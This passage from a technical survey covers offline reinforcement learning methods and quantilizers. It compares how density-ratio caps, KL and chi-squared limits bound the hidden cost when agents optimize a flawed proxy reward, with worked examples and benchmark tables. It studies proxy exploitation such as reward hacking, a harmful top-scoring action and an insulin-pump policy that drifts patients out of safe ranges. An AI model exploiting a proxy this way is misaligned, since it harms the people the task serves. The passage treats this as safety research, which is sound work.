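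BCQ's safety is limited by the accuracy of its generative model. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* bounds the overestimate that results when value updates take the best of N samples from an imperfect model. If the model and the behavior policy differ by at most 0.01 in the probability of any set of actions, the bound is 18% of the largest possible value for 10 samples and 87% for 100. The paper therefore treats N as a control on how cautious the agent is. BCQ can also be too cautious. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, it often did little better than behavior cloning on data from a half-trained policy.

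Their own method, BEAR, compares samples instead. It maximizes the lowest of several value estimates while keeping the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) between the agent's actions and the recorded ones below 0.05. MMD measures how similar two sets of samples are. With only four or five samples from each, it depends mostly on whether the two sets cover the same range and much less on how often each action occurs, so it works as a rough test of support. Replacing it with KL divergence gave worse results on the half-trained data.

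In practice BEAR may not enforce its constraint. It raises the weight of the penalty whenever the agent exceeds the limit, and when Wu, Tucker and Nachum ran it with the recommended limit, the weight kept rising throughout training. They concluded that the agent almost never satisfied the constraint, so BEAR was in effect applying a strong penalty. A fixed penalty did slightly better. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that BEAR became unstable on some narrow datasets.

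SPOT, the method in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimates the reference's probabilities explicitly, and its actor maximizes

Q(s, π(s)) + λ · log β(π(s)|s).

SPOT's derivation starts from the requirement that β(π(s)|s) stay above a threshold in every state. There are too many states to enforce this in each one, so SPOT constrains the average over states instead. An agent can therefore take actions that are very unlikely under β in a few states if it takes likely ones elsewhere. This may be tolerable when the aim is to limit extrapolation error, but those few states could be the ones that matter when the aim is to avoid a rare disaster.

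SPOT also favors common actions over rare ones within the support. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a small grid in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The agent must alternate between moving right and down to reach a goal, and the behavior policy becomes less likely to choose the correct move as the agent gets closer. The same happens to BRAC's policy. SPOT's policy chooses well at first but fails where the wrong move is much more common in the data.

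Their alternative, OSC, maximizes Q(s, a) plus a fixed bonus λ for any action with β(a|s) > ε. Inside this support, the agent can choose the best action even if it is rare in the data. But the bonus jumps at the boundary, where a small error in the estimate of β can add or remove the whole bonus. Gao and colleagues smooth the jump slightly and use a more accurate model of the data, but the method still depends more on that model than SPOT does.

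### Sample and neighborhood constraints

A method can avoid modeling the reference by never evaluating an unrecorded action. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates a state's value V(s) from the recorded actions alone. It minimizes the squared difference between Q(s, a) and V(s), with weight w > 1/2 when Q(s, a) is above V(s) and 1 − w when it is not. The target for Q is then r + γV(s′), which involves no maximum over actions.

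At w = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions, and as w approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. Suppose a state's recorded actions are worth 0 and 10. If they are equally common, w = 0.9 gives V = 9. If only one in ten is worth 10, the same w gives V = 5. How often the reference took each action therefore still influences an agent that uses only recorded actions, unless w is very close to 1.

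IQL obtains its policy by weighted imitation, as AWR does. Han and colleagues ran IQL with w at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on ten D4RL datasets and found that the best setting varied, so w needs tuning for each dataset. IQL also cannot learn that pushing slightly harder than in any recorded action would work better.

Mao and colleagues' neighborhood constraint allows such small departures. Their algorithm, ANQ, trains a network to adjust each recorded action toward a higher estimated value, within a radius of

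ε · exp(−αA(s, a)),

where A is the advantage and α controls how strongly the radius depends on it. Poor actions get a wide radius, because there is more to gain from changing them, and good actions get a narrow one. ANQ then selects among the adjusted actions with IQL's weighted average, and the policy imitates them.

With enough recorded actions in a state, the neighborhoods closely approximate the reference's support. But the number required grows quickly with the number of action dimensions. For the hopper's three torques, halving the radius multiplies it by about eight. The theorem also concerns a single state, and a dataset of continuous postures seldom contains exactly the same state twice, so in practice ANQ relies on the network to generalize between similar states. The reference might also never take an adjusted action, even if its torques are close to recorded ones.

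The type of constraint explains only part of a method's performance. Mao and colleagues compared ten methods on mazes in which a simulated four-legged ant has to join pieces of recorded routes. Over six tasks, ANQ averaged 73.6, IQL 65.4, SPOT 59.9 and TD3+BC 20.0. These results seem to favor looser constraints, but BCQ and BEAR, which use the same type of constraint as SPOT, averaged only about 24.

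### Pessimistic values

Instead of restricting actions, a method can lower their estimated values where data are scarce. The best-known example is conservative Q-learning (CQL). It adds a penalty to the critic's usual loss,

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and a is the recorded one. The first term is close to the highest value in the state, so reducing it pushes down whichever actions look best. The second term pushes the recorded action back up. An unseen action with an inflated value loses its advantage, while a recorded one largely keeps its value. Under CQL's assumptions, the agent's estimate of its own policy's value is a lower bound on the true value.

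Mao and colleagues count CQL as an implicit density constraint, because its penalty depends on how the agent's preferred actions compare with the recorded ones. CQL's weakness is excessive pessimism. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that penalties like CQL's make the value estimates drop sharply at the edge of the data, which makes it harder to learn a good policy. It proposes setting the values of unseen actions just below the value of the best action that the data supports. CQL also depends on adjustments to network design and training that its basic equation omits. When Fujimoto and Gu removed them, CQL's scores fell sharply on many tasks.

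*Lower-confidence-bound* methods make the penalty depend on uncertainty. A simple version trains several value networks and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from their average estimate. The estimates tend to be similar where the networks have data and to differ elsewhere, so unfamiliar actions lose value. Using the lowest of several estimates has a similar effect, and BEAR and TD3+BC both do this. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports that using the lowest estimate as the only safeguard can require as many as 500 networks on some datasets. Penalizing uncertainty also doesn't directly keep the agent close to the reference. If all the networks extrapolate in the same way, their estimates will agree even for an action that isn't in the data, and that action won't lose value.

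### Imitating a requested return

The Decision Transformer treats an episode as a sequence and trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict each action. It does not use a value function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the model's inputs as the states so far, the previous actions and the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. During training, the return-to-go is calculated from the rewards that actually followed. When the agent acts, the designer sets it to a high number, and the network produces the actions that would usually precede such a return.

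This method imitates the more successful part of the data, so it doesn't take a maximum that could pick out inflated values. But asking for a higher return than any in the dataset takes the network outside its training data, where it may not respond sensibly. The method can also imitate actions that succeeded only by luck. If a reckless leap usually ends in a fall but occasionally earns a very high return, the episodes with the highest returns may contain many leaps. The method also has trouble combining parts of different episodes. It scored zero on the four larger maze tasks in Mao and colleagues' comparison, where no single recorded route may be good enough.

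### The strongest recent methods

No single family of methods has proved best. PARS adds two safeguards to TD3+BC. It scales up the rewards while normalizing the critic's internal signals, and it trains the critic to assign very low values to impossible actions, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range. Both safeguards make estimated values fall rather than rise as actions move away from the data. ANQ uses a neighborhood constraint, and OSC uses a support constraint. All three methods date from 2025, and each reports better overall D4RL results than the methods it was compared with, but those methods differ, so the results do not rank the three.

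The 2026 method PIQL combines IQL with a support constraint, and Han and colleagues report that it had the best overall D4RL results among the methods they compared. IQL reweights the reference's actions once, while PIQL repeatedly reweights the actions of its own latest policy, so it can keep shifting probability toward the best recorded actions. If each round doubled the odds of an action that the reference takes 1% of the time, ten rounds would raise its probability to 91%, but the probability of an action that the reference never takes would stay at zero.

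Many recent methods also use *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into realistic actions by removing the noise in small steps. These models can represent several separate clusters of actions, so they do not average torques of −0.8 and 0.8 into 0. They can serve different kinds of constraint. OSC uses a diffusion model to estimate the support. Diffusion-QL, as Gao and colleagues describe it, makes the policy itself a diffusion model and keeps it close to the data with an imitation penalty, much as TD3+BC does. SfBC draws actions from a diffusion model of the data and resamples them according to their estimated values.

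*Flow policies* are closely related and learn a velocity field that turns noise into an action. Flow Q-learning trains one flow model to imitate the data and a second, faster policy to maximize value, with a penalty on the distance between their outputs. This is again a penalty method, with a more flexible model of the reference.

Chen, Yan and Zhao (2025), in *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go further and reward some departures from the data. Their method, ADAC, trains a diffusion policy with an imitation penalty and learns to predict the state an action leads to. It then takes 25 actions from a model of the behavior policy and predicts the states they would lead to. ADAC raises an action's value if its predicted state is worth more than a chosen quantile of those 25 states, and lowers it if the state is worth less, whether or not the dataset contains the action.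 The paper reports that ADAC scored best on most D4RL tasks in its comparison, with the clearest gains on the harder ones. The agent's protection against a bad unseen action therefore depends partly on how accurate its predictions are.

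## Which offline methods limit optimization as a quantilizer does?

Two policies can be close by one measure and far apart by another. Taylor's bound on hidden cost relies on the quantilizer's cap of 1/q on the density ratio. At least three offline methods have such a cap, although their designers had no reason to aim for one.

### Methods that cap the density ratio

Quantile filtered imitation learning (QFIL) aims for exactly a quantilizer's distribution. In *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) define the target probability of an action as β(a|s)/q if its estimated value is in the top fraction q under the reference policy β, and zero otherwise. To approximate this target, they first train a clone on the dataset and estimate the value of each action. The basic version assumes that the reference policy chooses all later actions. In each recorded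 state, they draw 100 actions from the clone and find the value that a fraction q of them exceed. They then discard the recorded actions whose values fall below it and clone the rest.

"Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning" chooses q to suit the amount of data. A smaller q means imitating better actions but fewer of them, and at q = 0.1 only about a tenth of the dataset remains. The paper's lower bound on QFIL's improvement over the reference includes a penalty of 2√(ε/q), where ε is the mean squared error of the value estimates under the reference. This is Taylor's argument with squared error as the cost. Squared error is never negative, and the filtered policy's density ratio to the reference is at most 1/q, so the policy's expected squared error is at most ε/q. A cap on the density ratio therefore limits the damage from wrong value estimates in the same way as the damage from a wrong reward.

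A simpler method, %BC, ranks whole recorded episodes by their return and trains a policy to imitate the top fraction q. Carey built quantilizers this way, ranking demonstrations by proxy reward. The selection makes each episode at most 1/q times as common in the training data as before, so this limit applies to a whole course of action.

However, the clone may not reproduce the selected episodes. Suppose half of all doctors give drug A morning and night, the other half give drug B both times, and mixing the two is dangerous. If the recorded state at night omits the morning's drug, a clone will mix them for half its patients, though no doctor ever did. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policy reproduces the selected episodes exactly if transitions are deterministic and the return depends only on the final state. Text generation fits this description,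 because the state is all the text so far.

*Best-of-N sampling* draws N actions from a model of the reference and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The agent can take an action only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N · β(a). The density ratio therefore never exceeds N, and Taylor's bound holds with N in place of 1/q. If no two actions have the same score, the exact probability of an action is

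π(a) = F(a)^N − F⁻(a)^N,

where F(a) is the reference's chance of drawing an action that scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) is its chance of drawing one that scores lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula and use it to correct a common mistake. Many researchers had taken the KL divergence from the reference to be ln N − (N − 1)/N, but this is only an upper bound. If the reference chooses between two actions by a fair coin toss, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large N is.

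*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) turned best-of-N sampling into an offline method by removing the network that adjusts each sampled action in BCQ. As N grows, the agent approaches the best policy within the reference's support. BCQ itself is not limited to that support, since its adjustments may produce actions the reference never takes.

Roboticists still use best-of-N sampling. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) chose it because the KL divergence of a flow policy is hard to compute, and they use N to set the anchor's strength. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also selects actions this way.

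### One bad action in a thousand

The table compares these methods with others in an invented case. The reference policy picks uniformly among 1,000 actions, whose proxy rewards are 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1.000. The top-scoring action does 1,000 units of hidden harm, and the others do none. The last column gives the results if the harmful action's proxy reward rises from 1 to 10.

| Agent | Proxy reward | Expected hidden cost | Expected hidden cost if the bad action scores 10 |
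|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.95 | 10 | 10 |
| Best of 10 | 0.91 | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential weights, temperature 0.1 | 0.90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same, with weights clipped at 100 | 0.89 | 7 | 8 |
| Maximizer within the support | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Best-of-10 and the quantilizer use only the ranking of the actions, so raising the bad action's score by 9 doesn't change their choices. The quantilizer earns slightly more proxy reward than best-of-10, as its optimality theorem implies. Exponential weighting, as in AWR, does about as well as best-of-10 with the original score, but raising the score by 9 multiplies the bad action's weight by e⁹⁰, so the agent takes that action almost every time.

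Programmers often clip these weights because very large ones make training unstable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues clip them at 100 in their exponentially weighted baseline. The weight depends on an action's advantage, which here is its score minus the reference's average score. Clipping limits the density ratio to 100 divided by the average weight, or about 8 in this case, which restores most of the quantilizer's protection.

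CRR's filter keeps any action that scores above the current policy's average. If that policy is still the reference, about half of the 1,000 actions pass and the density ratio is about 2. But the share that passes isn't fixed. If the bad action scored 1,000, the average would rise to 1.5 and only the bad action would pass. QFIL avoids this because its cutoff is a quantile, which one extreme score barely changes.

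A pure support constraint behaves like a quantilizer as q approaches 0, because the agent may put all its probability on any action that the reference ever takes. A threshold helps a little when actions are discrete, because allowing only actions with β(a|s) > ε keeps the agent's density ratio below 1/ε. In the table's case, though, any threshold that admits the other 999 actions also admits the bad one. With continuous actions such as torques, a threshold does not cap the density ratio.

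Sorted by what they limit or penalize, the main methods look like this:

| Quantity | Methods |
|---|---|
| Highest density ratio in each state | QFIL, best-of-N, clipped exponential weights |
| Highest density ratio over recorded episodes | %BC |
| Average log density ratio (KL divergence) | BRAC with a KL penalty, AWR without clipping |
| Which actions are allowed | BEAR, SPOT, OSC |
| Distance between actions | TD3+BC, ANQ |
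| Value estimates only | CQL, lower-confidence-bound methods |

### How much hidden cost each measure allows

While the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average of the ratio itself under the agent's own policy, minus 1. An average cannot exceed the maximum, and the average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so

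KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ ln(highest density ratio).

A cap on the density ratio therefore limits the other two measures, but a limit on either of them does not cap the ratio. Each measure gives its own bound on the agent's expected hidden cost, E_π[c]:

- If the highest density ratio is t, then E_π[c] ≤ t · E_β[c].
- If the chi-squared divergence is χ², then E_π[c] ≤ E_β[c] + σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the hidden cost under the reference.
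- If the KL divergence is K, then E_π[c] ≤ τK + τ ln E_β[exp(c/τ)] for every τ > 0.

The chi-squared bound comes from writing the difference in expected cost as a sum of products,

E_π[c] − E_β[c] = Σ [√β(a) · (c(a) − E_β[c])] · [(π(a) − β(a))/√β(a)],

and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The squares of the first factors add up to σ², and those of the second add up to χ². The KL bound follows from the earlier solution of the KL-penalized problem. With c in place of the proxy reward, no policy can raise Σ π(a) c(a) − τ · KL(π‖β) above τ ln Z, and Z is then the reference's average of exp(c/τ).

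Designers must assume more about unseen costs when they use a weaker measure. The density-ratio bound requires only a low average cost under the reference. The chi-squared bound also requires the cost to have a low variance, and the KL bound requires an exponential of the cost to have a finite average.

A chi-squared limit protects against rare disasters better than a KL budget does, but not as well as a cap on the density ratio. The next table gives the highest chance of disaster that each limit allows on its own when it is set to the highest value a 0.1-quantilizer can reach.

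| Chance under the reference | Density ratio at most 10 | χ² at most 9 | KL at most 2.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| One in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.009% | 13% |

Tightening the KL limit to one nat does not help much. In the case with 1,000 actions, it still permits a 22% chance of the bad action and an expected hidden harm of about 220. If the bad action scored 10, an agent maximizing proxy reward would use nearly all of the allowed divergence to make that action more likely. A limit on total variation distance, another common measure, allows even the rarest disaster a probability equal to the limit.

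Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence to bound true reward directly. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations of each reward. Their theorem, which they also prove with Cauchy–Schwarz, is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the agent must gain more than 0.44 standard deviations of proxy reward before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. It can gain at most one standard deviation at that χ², which would guarantee a gain of 0.63 standard deviations in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples in which some policy improves on the reference policy in both proxy and true reward, but the theorem's lower bound on true improvement is never positive.

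The theorem also requires r, the correlation between the two rewards, to be positive, so it doesn't apply to the case with 1,000 actions. There, one action with a hidden cost of 1,000 brings r down to about −0.05, and any cost above 167 would make r negative. Designers who checked the correlation on a sample that missed this action would find it perfect and wrongly conclude that the theorem applied. Taylor's bound doesn't require a positive correlation, but designers relying on the same sample would still underestimate the reference's hidden cost.

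### Heavy-tailed costs

For some distributions of hidden cost, the average of exp(c/τ) is infinite at every temperature, so the KL bound does not limit the average cost. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if exp(tx) times the probability of a value above x grows without limit for every t > 0. They prove that, for any such distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference and an arbitrarily high average cost, so no other argument can bound the average cost using KL divergence alone.

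The construction raises the total probability of all values above some cutoff. Suppose, for example, that the reference incurs a cost above x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, so its average cost is 1.5.

| Cutoff | Chance of a higher cost under the reference | Chance under the agent | Added expected cost | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

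The higher cutoff adds the same cost with one five-hundredth of the divergence. An agent could add any amount of cost within any KL limit by moving the cutoff far enough out. A 0.1-quantilizer could not, because its expected cost would be only 3.2 even if it happened to choose the highest-cost tenth of the reference's actions.

Quantilizing may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among all actions above a threshold of proxy reward, which is essentially the quantilizer's rule. They assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward does. As the threshold rises, the agent's expected true reward returns to the reference's average, because nearly all the top scores come from large errors. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, which is a little misleading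 because the agent ends up no worse than the reference. It would do worse only if high errors went with low true reward, as they do for the bad action in the earlier case.

Kwa and colleagues get the opposite result when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then increases the expected true reward without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it carries noise with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed, yet almost all of the very highest scores come from actions with large positive noise and a true reward of at most 1.

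They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text and found none that an agent could exploit with little optimization. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They conclude that heavy tails probably don't explain the fall in true reward that other researchers have measured under strong optimization, and they suspect the cause is errors that depend on the true reward.

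### Caps over many steps

QFIL and best-of-N sampling cap the density ratio separately in each state, so the cap for a whole episode is the product of the caps at each step. Suppose a robot's reference policy leans forward with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps, and the robot falls if it leans forward at all ten. If leaning forward always scores higher, an agent that 0.5-quantilizes each step falls in every episode, while the reference policy falls in one episode out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

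Laidlaw and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a simulated insulin pump for diabetes patients whose proxy reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy can stay close to the reference policy at every step, usually giving slightly less insulin, while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that limits on per-step action probabilities cannot, in general, guarantee any gain in true reward. In their own theorem, they therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, much as Kosoy's linear program compares visits to states.

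Li and colleagues' method may be a partial remedy. Their agent draws N short action sequences, called chunks, and carries out the best one before choosing again. With chunks of five actions, the cap over five steps is N instead of N⁵. In the robot's ten steps, two chunks with a cap of 2 each would allow a ratio of 4 instead of 1,024. Li and colleagues used chunks for other reasons, mainly faster learning and better exploration, but their results indicate that the tighter cap need not reduce performance much. After offline training on 25 robot manipulation tasks, best-of-N over chunks averaged 52, against 51 for best-of-N over single actions.

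A chunk cannot be as long as an episode, because the agent does not react to anything while it carries the chunk out. In a related version of the method, chunks of 10 actions worked better than chunks of 5, but chunks of 50 never succeeded.

### Quantile filtering on D4RL

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested QFIL on twelve D4RL datasets for the simulated bodies. They estimated the reference's values, improved the policy once, and compared QFIL with cloning, %BC and exponential weights.

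| Dataset | Behavior cloning | %BC | Exponential weights | QFIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 2.0 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 49.9 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 62.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 23.2 | 77.0 | 97.5 | 94.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 49.1 | 110.1 | 103.3 | 107.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 36.5 | 55.9 | 58.4 | 60.0 |

The cloning scores differ from the original D4RL ones, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful. The QFIL scores are for the best of four values of q between 0.05 and 0.5, which correspond to per-step caps between 20 and 2. Most of the gain over cloning comes from filtering of any kind, since %BC gets most of it without a value function.

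With repeated policy improvement on six maze tasks, QFIL averaged 50.4 and exponential weights averaged 22.0. CQL averaged 50.6 and IQL averaged 63.2 in their own papers. QFIL fell furthest behind IQL on the two largest mazes.

However, Brandfonbrener and colleagues got these scores by having each trained policy take its single most likely action at every step. A quantilizer chooses actions at random, and Taylor's bound depends on this, so the tested policies were not working quantilizers and the bound does not cover them.

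Of the four gaits in the earlier hopper example, the 0.1-quantilizer was most likely to choose the long hop. If it always took that gait instead of sampling, it would never leap, so its hidden cost would fall to zero. But it would make the long hop 20 times as likely as the reference does. If the hidden cost had been in the long hop, the agent would have incurred twice what the bound allows. Carey's quantilizer for the hopper did not sample either. Its networks predicted a movement of −1, 0 or 1 at each joint, and the agent used the average prediction, which could be a movement that nobody had demonstrated.

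Ghasemipour and colleagues' results are better evidence here, because their agent still draws N actions at random when they test it. In each state, the agent therefore gives any action at most N times the probability density that its model of the reference does. On most of the datasets for the simulated bodies, N = 5 was enough for a large improvement. Taking the best of five random actions at each step raised the half-cheetah's return from about 0 to about 2,000. On one kitchen task, the agent scored 74.6 with N = 8, while behavior cloning scored 46.2.

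## How much better than its data can an anchored policy become?

Best-of-N sampling clearly beat cloning on the half-cheetah and in the kitchen, as prediction (a) requires, and other offline methods make similar gains. *Quantile Q-Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 52 for cloning and 86 for its own method across nine D4RL datasets for the simulated bodies. But the gains are uneven. On the medium half-cheetah data, cloning scores 42.6 and none of the six other methods compared scores above 49.5. The paper also tests the methods on two tasks from NeoRL2, a benchmark that adds practical complications such as delays and safety constraints. On the rocket-recovery task, the recorded behavior scores 75.3 and the best method 83.2. On the half-cheetah task with safety constraints, the recorded behavior scores 73.6, and none of the seven methods matches it.

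An agent may fail to improve because the data contain nothing better, because it misjudges values, or because its anchor prevents the better behavior. Mild optimization itself causes only the third problem.

### Filtering and stitching

An agent can beat its data by *filtering*, which means copying the better recorded actions and dropping the rest. It can also do so by *stitching*, which joins parts of different episodes into a route that nobody recorded. Suppose a robot has three recorded episodes in a small maze:

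- from the start to a junction, then into a dead end, for a reward of 0
- from the start into a side room, for a reward of 0.6
- from a back door to the same junction, then on to the goal, for a reward of 1

No recorded episode leads from the start to the goal. The table shows what different methods do from the start.

| Method | First move | Move at the junction | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
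| Cloning | Junction or side room, equally often | Goal or dead end, equally often | 0.55 |
| Cloning the best episode from the start | Side room | – | 0.6 |
| One round of improvement | Side room | Goal | 0.6 |
| Repeated improvement | Junction | Goal | 1 |

In the first round of improvement, the agent values each move as if the reference policy made all the later ones. The recorded robots went on from the junction to the goal only half the time, so the junction is worth 0.5 and the side room looks better. But the agent also learns to turn toward the goal at the junction. In the second round, it evaluates the junction with that turn included. The junction's value rises to 1, and the agent now goes there instead of to the side room.

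The clone also reaches the goal a quarter of the time. Its choice at the junction doesn't depend on how it got there, so it sometimes joins the two episodes by chance.

Stitching can help even when every recorded episode is flawless. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that moves one object in each recorded episode. By joining two episodes, an agent can move two objects in a row, which no recorded episode contains.

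### What the data have to cover

Theorists measure whether a dataset contains the pieces of a good policy with a *concentrability coefficient*. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset made up of that action in that state. The coefficient is

C(π) = max d_π(s, a)/μ(s, a),

where the maximum runs over all states and actions. In the maze, the stitched route consists of two moves, and each of them is one of the five recorded moves. Its coefficient is therefore (1/2)/(1/5) = 2.5. A policy that makes any unrecorded move has an infinite coefficient.

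Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, analyze a pessimistic agent that lowers its value estimates where data are scarce. With S states and N recorded transitions, its expected return falls short of that of a comparison policy π by at most about

√(S · C(π) / ((1 − γ)⁵N)),

leaving aside constants and logarithms. They state the result for the optimal policy but note that any comparison policy will do. With enough data, the agent therefore does about as well as the best policy that the data cover, even if no recorded episode followed that policy. They also prove a lower bound for every method. Unless C is very close to 1, the worst-case shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/√N.

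This theorem sets the formal limit on offline learning, and it uses the same ratio of visits that Kosoy's linear program limits. If a policy departs from the reference by ten times the factor, an agent needs about ten times the data to match its return. However, the theorem does not limit the agent's own ratio, so the agent may match the return of a policy that stays close to the reference without staying as close itself.

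Pessimism isn't always the best choice. If there is only one state and the best action makes up more than half the data, the expected shortfall from copying the most common action shrinks exponentially with N, while the pessimistic agent's guarantee improves only as 1/√N.

The bound also grows with the number of states, and a robot's joint angles and speeds can combine in more ways than any dataset could cover. In practice, a network has to generalize from some states to others. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, prove that good coverage does not guarantee that such generalization will work. In their first theorem, every policy has a coefficient of at most 16, and the learner is given just two candidate value functions, one of which is the true value function for any given policy. Even so,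 any method with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples loses a fixed fraction of the highest possible return in some environment. For 10³⁰ states, that is about ten billion samples, ignoring a constant factor.

The difficulty comes from *over-coverage*. The dataset includes states that no policy can reach, and these create spurious correlations that leave the learner unsure how the environment works. Their second theorem excludes this case by requiring that policies generated the data. The number of samples needed is then at least of the order of the smallest of

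S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)),

where C is a limit on every policy's coefficient. This is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because 2^(C/32) is only 4 when C is 64 and does not reach a million until C is about 640.

Both theorems concern worst cases, which can be ruled out by stronger assumptions, such as that updating any candidate value function always gives another candidate. But the theorems show that an agent can miss a good policy even when its data cover that policy well. Loosening the anchor would not remove this limit, which comes from value learning.

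### When does offline reinforcement learning beat cloning?

Cloning is much simpler than offline reinforcement learning, and with good demonstrations it may be enough. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two on tasks where the total reward is at most 1, such as those that an agent either completes or fails. Let C be the optimal policy's coefficient and H = 1/(1 − γ) the effective length of the task. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, their bounds on the shortfall are

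- for cloning, (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N
- for pessimistic offline learning, √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

If the demonstrator is perfect, C is 1, the first term for cloning disappears, and no offline method can improve on the remaining SH/N in the worst case. If the demonstrator is imperfect, cloning's first term remains no matter how much data there is, while both terms for offline learning shrink toward zero as the data grows.

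Even when the data come from experts, offline learning has an advantage over cloning if only a few states are critical. A robot crossing an open room can take many directions and still arrive, but it has to be precise at a narrow doorway. Rewards let an agent learn quickly that most directions across the room are fine, while a clone tries to reproduce whatever the expert happened to do. Offline learning also has an advantage if the data include mistakes. If noisy data still cover what the optimal policy does, the bound for offline learning grows only as √H, while the bound for cloning an equal amount of expert data grows as H.

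Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated manipulation tasks with CQL, the method that lowers the values of unseen actions. The noisy data include failed attempts. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

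On the longest task, replacing cloning with CQL adds 9 percentage points, and replacing the expert data with noisy data adds another 62. The failures in the noisy data help because the agent learns from them what to avoid and how to recover.

Kumar and colleagues had to tune CQL to get these scores, though they used only the offline data to do so. Without tuning, CQL's success rates on expert data were 22.8%, 20.0% and 12.3%, about the same as cloning's or worse. In a large maze with expert data, cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time, while even tuned CQL never succeeded.

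### One round of improvement

A quantilizer reweights its reference only once, so it matters how much an agent gains from further rounds of improvement. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared agents that used the same KL penalty but improved their policies a different number of times. The one-round agent estimates the reference policy's values and then improves the policy once. The multi-round agent repeats both steps several times, training fully at each step. The continuous agent alternates between tiny updates to its values and its policy, as most actor-critic methods do. The table averages their D4RL scores over hopper, half-cheetah and walker.

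| Data | Cloning | One round | Several rounds | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Medium | 54.0 | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Medium-expert | 67.3 | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |

One round was best except on random data, where QFIL, which also improved its policy once, scored only 7.0 with the hopper.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the losses from further rounds of improvement by treating errors in the value estimates as a second reward. If ε(s, a) is the error in one update, a policy's estimated value is its true value plus the discounted sum of the errors at the states and actions it visits. Each round moves the policy toward actions with large positive errors. These are most common where data are scarce, so the next round relies on worse estimates. In their gridworld, one state reliably gives a reward of 1, and many others give noisy rewards that average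 −0.5. A few of the bad states look good in the data by chance, and because the agent reuses the same data each time, every round moves it further toward them.

More rounds help when the data cover the alternatives well and the reference policy is too poor to show what a good first move could lead to, as in the maze. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium half-cheetah data, one round worked better once a small share of the episodes came from the medium policy. This is encouraging for quantilizers, because designers would choose a competent reference, and most of the gain on these tasks then comes from the first reweighting.

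### Where offline methods lose performance

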